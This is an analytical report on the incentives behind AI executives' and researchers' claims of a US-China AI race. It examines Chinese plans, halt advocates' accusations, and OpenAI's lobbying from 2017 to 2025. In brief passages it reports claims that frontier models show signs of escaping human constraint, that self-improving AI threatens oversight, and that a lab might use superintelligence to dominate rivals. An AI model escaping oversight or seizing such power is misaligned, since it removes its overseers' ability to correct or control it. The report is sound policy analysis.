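# Financial and institutional incentives behind AI insiders' talk of a national race

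## The race claim and the people who make it

Many American politicians, technology executives and researchers describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China that the United States must win. This report uses "race framing" to mean presenting AI development as a contest between nations that one side must win. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing such a race emerged in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The idea has since become official language in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI, and the Trump administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by stating that the United States is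 in a race for global dominance.

The contest centres on the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs.

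Chip sellers and investors make the race claim, but so do some of the people best known for warning that AI could end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which was founded by researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote "Situational Awareness" (2024), a widely read essay on superintelligence and national security. Both are safety-affiliated insiders, meaning current or former members of a frontier lab who are publicly identified with concern about catastrophic AI risk. Their sharpest critics are halt advocates, who want an enforced international stop to the development of superintelligence. Halt advocates mostly agree with the insiders about how powerful AI will become and how soon, but disagree with them about whether anyone could keep control of it.

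### The parts of the claim

Spelled out, the race claim is a short argument:

1. AGI is near.
2. The first country to build it gains a lasting advantage over all the others.
3. China is trying to build it first.
4. Therefore the United States, alone or with other democracies, must move fast.

AI insiders were early to suggest that AGI could arrive within a few years. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and Amodei later wrote that the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By contrast, the 2,778 other experts who answered a survey in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected timelines have since shortened quickly. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here.

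*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument that a lead in AI could become a lasting advantage, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems will at some point do most AI research. Better systems will then produce further improvements faster, so a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. The leader could use its AI to develop new weapons, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Enough superiority to neutralise every rival easily is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage". Andrea Miotti, one of the paper's authors, has also co-written a proposal for international restrictions on superintelligence, so this is an account by opponents of the doctrine, though it draws largely on its proponents' own words.

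A fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability when AI progress accelerates. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and AI capability doubles every six months. The follower always has about 71 per cent of the leader's capability. If AI takes over the research and the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same three-month delay leaves the follower with one eighth. The advantage is therefore temporary unless growth keeps accelerating or the leader uses the gap to stop the follower, by force, threat or negotiation. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both hope for negotiation. In Amodei's "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI and bargains from it.

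Security specialists are less convinced that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the journalist Derek Thompson that people who work on nuclear security find it very hard to accept that superintelligence would cancel a nuclear deterrent. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Sheehan accepts that the United States and China face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off, but he doubts that either would gain a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. Others expect espionage to eliminate any lead. None of these claims can be tested until superintelligent systems exist.

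The argument for "moving fast" also assumes that the winner will control what it has built, since coming first is worth nothing otherwise. Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to slow down at the critical moment and do safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the American government cares about safety and China does not launch a preventive war before the United States gets there. They think it also assumes that Washington could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese regime with acceptable losses. They add that even if China is not racing now, American talk of a race may push it into one.

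China's intentions matter as much to advocates of a halt as to anyone else. Thompson reports repeatedly hearing, in conversations about AI safety, that America must slow down but cannot, because it could do so only if China did too, and China will not. Anyone who believes China will not slow down has a reason to reject a halt, however great they think the danger is.

### Opposite policies from the same claim

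"Move fast" could mean several policies. A country can speed up its own companies, slow its rival, or try to make the rest of the world depend on its products. American companies have argued for each of these, citing the need to beat China.

The best-known way to slow a rival is export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models abroad. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on China in October 2022. Amodei has called for tighter ones, warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, which designs the most sought-after AI chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

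A third use of the claim is to argue against legal limits on AI companies. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before release. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

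The disagreement over chips comes partly from different ideas of what winning the race means. If the race ends with AGI, chips are the bottleneck and it makes sense to withhold them from China. David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, instead described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". On that view, every American chip sold in China brings victory closer. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia's powerful H200 chips go to China under certain conditions, which seems inconsistent with a belief that the country is in a race to superintelligence.

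Much of this history comes from the publication Transformer. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research institutes that helped shape the Biden-era approach, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses all this, and its article criticizes positions that its funder's grantees helped advance.

### Is China racing to AGI?

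The first reason to doubt the race claim is what the Chinese government has published. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through existing industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does mention AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. Even this may sound stronger in English than it is, because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can equally mean "general-purpose AI".

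Published plans are weak evidence by themselves, since a government racing in secret would be unlikely to announce it. Its use of computing power is harder to hide. China is short of advanced chips, and a state determined to reach AGI first would presumably concentrate them in one or a few large projects. Transformer found no concerted move to do so. This is evidence against a state-run race, but weaker evidence against a race run by companies. Companies run the American effort, and the US government hasn't pooled the frontier labs' chips either.

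Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. The clearest evidence is the record of a May 2026 meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. Li and Wen (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a newspaper digest of the record, quote Liang as saying that DeepSeek works only on the main line towards AGI and that its commercial products are by-products. Liang plans to get there with models that keep learning after their release and can then develop their own successors, according to the extracts in ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). An institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the record, but DeepSeek has not officially confirmed it, as EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) notes. Liang was also talking to people whose money DeepSeek wanted, so he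 had reasons to sound ambitious, as a founder in San Francisco would.

Other company heads talk in similar terms. In July 2026, Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), announced an AGI research plan to staff. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang regards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces AI, as a critical path to AGI and a risk to human oversight. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and called his view an outlier.

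The companies' means are much smaller than their aims. Liang estimated that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 high-end chips, roughly a twentieth of what its American rivals have, and that it lagged them by 12 to 18 months. Funding is growing, however. Transformer earlier compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. Lin (2026) reports in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* that DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) from investors including a national AI industry fund. The Chinese state now owns part of a company whose founder says it exists to build AGI. This minority stake falls far short of a Manhattan Project, but it blurs the line between what the companies want and what the government wants.

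Wanting AGI is also not the same as wanting it first. In the same meeting, Liang spoke of cutting the gap with the United States to six months, then three, which is a plan to follow more closely. Chorzempa likewise thinks Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to safety and control problems. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe true AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world. If so, it would probably arrive more gradually than the software-driven explosion that the dominance doctrine depends on. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), gives the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

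Chinese official language on AI shifted in the autumn of 2026, though not obviously towards racing. In July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, according to Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). In September, after a week of American warnings that AI might destroy humanity, Beijing was still dismissing such talk as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Two months later Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), added that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations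 and even threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay weakens the old argument that Beijing sees AI purely as an economic tool. If China's leaders believe in an intelligence explosion, they have grasped the premise from which American race advocates start. But Qing Yuan calls for international cooperation, beginning with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief, and for keeping AI under human control. Qing Yuan complains about other countries' export controls but does not call for either winning a race or slowing down. The essay may also express only the journal's view. Days after it appeared, President Trump met Xi and said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

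As of December 2026, it is fairly clear that several Chinese companies want to build AGI. There is little public evidence that the Chinese state is directing an effort to get there before the United States, and in October Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". But much of the evidence for that conclusion predates the Liang transcript and the *Qiushi* essay, and Thompson found that experts who used to be sure of it are less sure now. It is unknown what Chinese leaders say to one another in private, or what they would do if an American lab seemed about to pull well ahead.

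The evidence does not settle the race claim, so listeners have to decide how far to trust the people who make it. Many of those people have a conflict of interest because they stand to gain if others accept the claim. Transformer acknowledges that some are "true believers" and that others want contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. The same person can believe the claim and also want these things. What, if anything, does it show that people gain from making the claim?

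## What halt advocates allege

Halt advocates mostly think these incentives reveal a great deal, but their accusations differ. Some accuse people at the frontier labs of playing up competition with China to justify what they already wanted to do. Others, including one of the oldest organisations in the field, barely mention motives.

### The accusations

The harshest charge comes from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. Elmore's *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed") is undated, but it mentions Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War (the US administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025). Elmore argues that Anthropic's reputation as the careful lab is itself harmful, because people who think one developer is responsible hesitate to oppose the industry as a whole.

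Elmore then accuses Dario Amodei of having "planned to kick off a cold war between the US and China" with himself as the winner, and of pitching this future to recruits at OpenAI and later Anthropic, before most of the world had noticed AI. The alleged plan is a kind of "pivotal act", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for using superintelligence to stop everyone else from building it. Elmore says that MIRI, a non-profit that now campaigns for a halt, once entertained such plans but has since turned to working for a global treaty. Elmore also alleges that Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, the founder of Open Philanthropy, meant to make Anthropic "the darling of the US National Security apparatus" and for the company then to own the Earth once its model, Claude, was superintelligent.

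Parts of this are on the public record. Anthropic openly supplies Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. It has loosened its voluntary safety commitments. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third, but in May 2025 it released a third-level model without publishing a definition. A spokesperson said a revision in October 2024 had already replaced the promise. Anthropic at first withheld its support for SB 1047, the California safety-testing bill, and asked for changes. Amodei wrote to the governor in favour of the bill only after lawmakers had amended it.

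The plan itself is an inference. Elmore gives no source for what Amodei told recruits, and introduces the favoured-developer story with "from what I can tell". The plan is also hard to test, because Elmore counts opposite kinds of behaviour as evidence for it. He takes Anthropic's courting of the military as the plan in action, and its fight with the military over control of Claude as a sign of a future company strong enough to defy an elected government. The accusation is more about power than money. Someone who wanted to decide the world's future might happily give away a fortune, so financial records alone would not expose the motive.

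Leahy, Alfour and colleagues made a broader charge in *The Compendium*, their long case against building AGI, published in autumn 2024. They write that the companies racing to AGI have co-opted much of the work on AI safety and governance, and are "increasingly stoking nation-state conflict in order to justify racing". The companies' talk of conflict with China is public, but the motive is Leahy and colleagues' interpretation. Their summary also says that people race because they believe AI will bring extreme power to whoever builds it first. Both explanations could be true, since someone can believe that and still use China mainly as an excuse. When a reader commented on the prologue's adversarial tone, Leahy and colleagues replied that it was "an explicit choice" and that they were waiting to see whether it put people off.

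An older complaint is that Anthropic's founders were racing before China was a factor. According to Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei argued there, after the company had built GPT-2, that it should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He reasoned that a longer lead would leave more time to make the most capable models safe. Aschenbrenner later applied the same reasoning to countries. The plan did not work out at OpenAI. The company opened GPT-3 to commercial customers in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta began pressing for bigger models of their own. Hao also reports that Chinese companies and investors invested heavily in large models only after ChatGPT had shown that they could sell. If so, some of the people who now warn about Chinese competition helped to create it. That is weak evidence about their sincerity, however,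 because a researcher who believed that a safety-minded lab should come first would have done the same.

### The case that leaves motives out

MIRI's reply to Aschenbrenner contains no financial accusation against him. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote it in June 2024, the month "Situational Awareness" appeared. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarised the reply, and Mowshowitz (2024) reproduced the text in *The Leopold Model*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it. Bensinger agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence looks more like 5 or 15 years away than 50, that mistakes could kill everyone, and that the labs are not serious about the core risks.

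Aschenbrenner and Bensinger disagree about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can probably solve it if the United States has enough of a lead, though he concedes that "muddling through" is in some sense a terrible plan. Bensinger thinks that controllable superintelligence is far more speculative than superintelligence itself, and that the winner of the race would therefore only be the first to build a "doomsday device". He wants the United States to lead an international alliance that prohibits AI smarter than people. As a first step, governments could confine frontier development to a few computing clusters and monitor them all in the same way, with no exceptions for any government. That would at least make it possible to shut development down later.

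This seems to be the institute's general position. In *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a newly hired MIRI employee called Bensinger's reply typical of MIRI's views. Two years later, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) still described a halt as the only one of a paper's governance scenarios without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

The case for a halt does not depend on showing that anyone acted in bad faith. If Bensinger is right about alignment, people who sincerely believe in the race are as dangerous as those who promote it cynically. Proof that Aschenbrenner wrote only for profit would not show that Washington and Beijing could agree on a treaty or keep to it. Aschenbrenner thinks either side could break out of one too easily. Mowshowitz observes that each man considers the other's plan impractical, and worries that both could be right. Still, some readers commenting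 on the review asked whether Aschenbrenner's new investment fund explained the essay.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's story of a race helps create the dangerous world it purports only to describe. It draws on Nathan Sears, who studied why governments failed to eliminate plausible existential threats during the twentieth century. He attributes this failure to governments treating the threats as dangers to the nation, to be met with military force and deterrence, rather than as dangers to humanity. The essay's objection applies even to sincere warnings, since they can start a race as easily as false ones.

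### Lying, bias or selection

The accusations that do concern motives run together three different claims:

- **Insincerity:** insiders say that there is a race they must win, but do not believe it.
- **Motivated reasoning:** they do believe it, but partly because the belief is convenient. Incentives have bent a sincere opinion.
- **Selection:** labs and investors hire, fund and promote people who believed it already.

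A speaker who would make the claim whether or not it was true provides no evidence for it. A biased speaker provides some, but less than an impartial one would. If insiders were selected for holding the view, each may have reasoned well, but it would be a mistake to treat the number who agree as a poll of experts.

Selection can make belief in a national race much more common inside a lab than in the field, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers believe in the race, and a lab hires 20 per cent of the believers but only 5 per cent of the rest. Half of its 80 staff then believe in the race, compared with a fifth of the field, although nobody has lied or distorted the evidence. This can happen even if the lab never asks applicants about China, because people who think that racing is wrong are less likely to apply.

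The three claims also lead to different expectations about what the record of a particular case should contain.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Private doubts in emails, memos or testimony; a different story for each audience; silence once the claim stops paying | Private statements that match the public ones; real sacrifices for the belief |
| Motivated reasoning | A shift of view, in the convenient direction, after the speaker acquired a stake | The same view before the stake; a similar shift among people with nothing to gain |
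| Selection | A view that the speaker held before the stake; sceptics who left or whom nobody would hire or fund | No difference in views between the people whom labs and investors chose and those they passed over |

This evidence is hard to interpret. Private doubts seldom come to light without a leak or a lawsuit, so their absence proves little. A shift of view may have a cause other than incentives, because ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave everyone new reasons to think about AGI and China. It is therefore useful to compare insiders with people who watched the same events but had no stake. It can also be hard to say when a stake begins, since a researcher who hopes to found an AI company has something to gain years before owning any shares in one. The explanations can also combine, since a lab may select people who already believe in the race and then give them reasons not to reconsider.

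If Elmore's story about the recruits is true, Amodei described AI as a contest with China before it was on the world stage. He would then have held the view before Anthropic had government customers, so their money could not have produced it. That would favour selection over motivated reasoning, although it would also fit the deliberate plan that Elmore alleges. Leahy and colleagues come closer to alleging insincerity, but their wording does not strictly require it, because people can believe a claim and still raise it only when it is useful to them. Such selective emphasis would show up as a pattern in when the speaker brings up China, and to whom, rather than as private doubt.

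### The scholarly version

Academic criticism of race talk began before most of the investment in AI arrived. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also acknowledged that the talk reflected real changes, including competition between companies for scarce researchers and China's announcement of its ambitions.

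Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later put the criticism more strongly in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). A passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, apparently from this essay, says the story of a US–China race for dominance began as "a fiction" and in important ways remains one. It says that nobody can race alone, that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between companies headquartered in the United States. It adds that many prominent promoters of the story stand to benefit through investments, looser regulation and other kinds of influence, and that some recommend policies that would directly benefit them. These interests can be checked, and the passage doesn't accuse anyone of lying. The word "fiction" is now harder to apply to Chinese companies, though not necessarily to the Chinese state, because of what DeepSeek's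 founder reportedly told investors in 2026.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim then wrote "When the Chips are Down", a study of how technology companies and investors have used the race claim. Rendall and colleagues cite it as an unpublished paper of 28 April 2026. Liu's article in Transformer on the selling of the race draws heavily on it. Liu takes a historical approach, comparing what companies and investors said about China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress with the policies they wanted and the contracts they won. The article also includes interviews with China specialists.

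According to Liu, American technology companies adopted the race claim to prevent regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Liu calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. This change is consistent with the charge of insincerity but doesn't prove it, because Facebook's prospects in China and American opinion had also changed.

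Defence companies then used the same argument to press for military spending. In 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale had won a $249 million agreement with the Department of Defense in 2022, so his testimony cannot have helped win it, though it may have helped with later ones. The department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

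Transformer also traces influence through appointments. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Liu describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders". Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission, was among the officials behind the export controls of October 2022. The Trump administration drew its leading AI appointees from a different network, people who had worked for or invested alongside Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Chip policy shifted from withholding chips towards selling them, though the official reason was still the race.

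This history supports the claim that people who talk about a race often profit from the policies they recommend. It cannot show how much the talk helped bring about those policies. That would require a comparison with companies that lobbied without mentioning China, or that mentioned it and got nothing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If Sacks is right, everyone with something to ask for will mention China, including people who would have worried about it anyway, so mentioning it is weak evidence of what a speaker believes.

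Liu concedes that some advocates of the race story are "true believers" with legitimate concerns, so insincerity cannot be the general explanation. Liu's main complaint is that the story misdescribes China and damages cooperation. This complaint does not depend on the advocates' motives. Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant there pointed out that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

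Two of the study's authors work at organisations that Coefficient Giving funds. Hashim edits Transformer, and Liu is a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center. The authors still criticised the Biden-era policy, which the foundation's grantees had helped to shape. Selection is harder to rule out than direct influence, because a foundation that worries about catastrophic risk may well prefer writers who already doubt that racing is wise. Campaign groups also rely on donors who share their fears. MIRI reported "some generous donations" in the same newsletter that restated its case for a halt. These sums are tiny beside the value of a frontier lab, but they still pay salaries. Ó hÉigeartaigh, at least, was publishing on the dangers of race rhetoric eight years before the study appeared.

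Liu's article quotes nobody at a frontier lab privately doubting the race. The closest it comes is quoting an American official who dealt with Sam Altman's warnings about China in 2017 and concluded that they were "just being used as a sales pitch".

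## OpenAI's appeals to government about China, 2017–2025

The "sales pitch" remark comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Sam Altman, which the New Yorker published in April 2026. It concerns a time when OpenAI was less than two years old and still a non-profit. Altman had written on his blog in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. According to extracts from the article in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, OpenAI's founders vowed not to put speed before safety, its articles of incorporation made benefiting humanity a legal duty, and programmers took significant pay cuts to work there. The founders saw Google as their competitor, and Altman reportedly persuaded Elon Musk to contribute by arguing that Google should not be the one to develop AI.

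### The 2017 pitch

In the summer of 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials that China was already running an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. When they pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings, and after one he promised an official evidence but never provided it. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that an official who had looked into the claim called it a sales pitch. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

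Altman replied that he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way. He disputed the wording, but not the meetings or the request for money. All these accounts depend on one magazine article and its unnamed officials. China published its national AI plan in 2017, so Altman may have been repeating a rumour that grew out of it. If so, he still asked for billions based on a claim he had heard and did not check.

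The pitch also fits badly with what his colleagues were discussing that year. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and now its president, came up with what staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, the company's ethics adviser, had suggested an international body to prevent an arms race, but Brockman talked instead about playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps in a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described the goal as a prisoner's dilemma "where all of the nations need to give us funding". Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor but abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious, though Mowshowitz thinks the reporting shows that he was.

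Leaders who believed that China was racing to AGI should have found it unthinkable to offer China a place in the bidding. This is the closest the public record comes to showing that OpenAI's leaders said different things to different audiences. Still, Brockman's idea is poor evidence of Altman's beliefs, and Clark now works for a competitor. The idea is even weaker evidence of what Brockman or Altman believed by 2025, when Chinese companies were releasing models close to OpenAI's own.

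### Altman's public case

Altman hardly used China as an argument in his first Senate testimony, in May 2023. None of his remarks quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) mentions China. In those remarks, he told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer, that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that new laws should not stop smaller companies and open-source researchers from innovating. He also proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences, and said that he owned no equity in OpenAI.

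By July 2024, rivalry with authoritarian states was at the centre of Altman's argument. In a Washington Post article, "Who will control the future of AI?", he said there were only two options. Either the United States and its allies would lead in AI and share its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power. He wanted better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms, perhaps overseen by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The data centres and power plants would have helped OpenAI, but the security measures and international norms would also have constrained it.

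That December he told Fox Business that the United States "has got to lead in A.I. innovation" because adversaries would use the technology too, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). He gave the interview alongside the head of the defence company Anduril.

He returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be disastrous for the American lead. Two years earlier he had taken nearly the opposite position, proposing an agency to license AI, and by November 2026 he was proposing limits on AI again.

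Altman may have changed his position because he followed the incentives. Mowshowitz reads the New Yorker article as showing that Altman played the dangers of AI up or down depending on which was useful to him. But critics also suspected a commercial motive in 2023. Large companies can obtain licences more easily than new ones, and Fortune (2024) reported that Vice President-elect JD Vance worried that regulation would protect the companies already in the lead. Altman answered that OpenAI had been "the little up-and-comer very recently". If asking for regulation and opposing it both count as evidence of greed, neither tells us much. The change itself is more informative, because it suited OpenAI at a time when the company had more to lose from delay and faced a government hostile to regulation. But the competition with China had changed too. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025,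 and people with no stake in OpenAI also concluded that the American lead was smaller than they had thought.

### The Action Plan submission

OpenAI made its case most fully in its response to the Trump administration's call for ideas for the AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the response on 13 March 2025. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI says the plan can make American-led AI prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). OpenAI groups its requests under five headings and makes a separate argument about China under each.

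| Request | Argument about China | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: shield companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government from state rules on frontier models, and from liability | States can enforce their laws on American companies more easily than on Chinese ones, so China benefits | American developers, above all those large enough for such rules to cover |
| Copyright: protect training on copyrighted works as "fair use", which requires no permission or payment | Chinese developers will use the material anyway, and if Americans cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over" | OpenAI, Google and other developers, at the expense of publishers, authors and studios |
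| Export policy: keep advanced chips from China, but let more countries buy them and remove national caps | China will otherwise press other countries to adopt its AI, as it did with Huawei's equipment | American chip and AI companies with foreign customers, including OpenAI |
| Data centres: tax credits, loans, government purchase commitments and faster permits | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that the CCP backs | OpenAI, cloud companies, builders and energy suppliers |
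| Government adoption: faster security approval and purchasing, quicker clearances, and money for custom national security models | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration, security services and military | Frontier labs that sell to the government |

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and wrote that OpenAI invoked it in every policy proposal. This is true of the five headings but slightly overstated for the individual proposals. For example, OpenAI gave no specific argument about China for its proposals to digitise public records and to let families spend education savings on training as electricians.

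The submission includes some safety measures. Companies could test models on secure federal premises, and the government would share classified intelligence about threats, including the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But participation would be "purely voluntary", and OpenAI never mentions the possibility that people could lose control of AI, the danger Altman had written about ten years earlier. OpenAI also omits the international norms from his Washington Post article. Instead, it wants American diplomats to represent "American company interests" in standards bodies and encourage other countries to adopt "pro-growth" safety policies.

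The administration gave the companies much of what they wanted. Its plan, published in July 2025, called for removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up government purchases. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the White House also issued executive orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI. The effect of OpenAI's submission is hard to judge, because the administration had declared most of these aims before asking for comments. Lehane told Fox Business that the administration had been "incredibly accessible".

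In October 2025, OpenAI asked the government for further support. Lehane (2025) now warned of an "electron gap", because China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, wider tax credits that would cover AI servers and data centres, and grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. OpenAI was then planning to invest over $400 billion in its Stargate data centres within three years.

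### Was OpenAI typical?

OpenAI's use of this argument would reveal little about OpenAI in particular if everyone in the industry used it, and two academic papers suggest that it was common.

Leach studied 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight, including Altman's first, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages of about three lines by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept repeating and senators took up: AI will bring huge benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies building it serve the nation's values. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism". An Nvidia executive spoke of preserving the American lead, and the head of a deepfake-detection company warned senators against copying China's style of regulation. Senators soon made similar points, including Chris Coons, who worried about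 China building Communist Party values into its AI.

Leach's method can show that these ideas were present but not how common they were, because the paper doesn't count how many witnesses mentioned China or how often. The paper also lists ten industry representatives among 16 participants, a total that does not match the 21 witnesses. AI nationalism also covers much more than the idea of a race. Leach's example from Altman is his remark about small companies and open-source research, so Altman seems to have invoked China less than some of his peers did in 2023.

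Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, compares the Action Plan submissions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon as part of a legal argument against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He finds national security language in all four. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and, like OpenAI, wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic warned that developers might move abroad if the United States could not supply enough energy, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. Amazon linked national security to open markets. Abiri chose these passages to illustrate his argument and did not sample the submissions systematically, so his paper is good evidence that other companies used language similar to OpenAI's, but not that the whole industry did.

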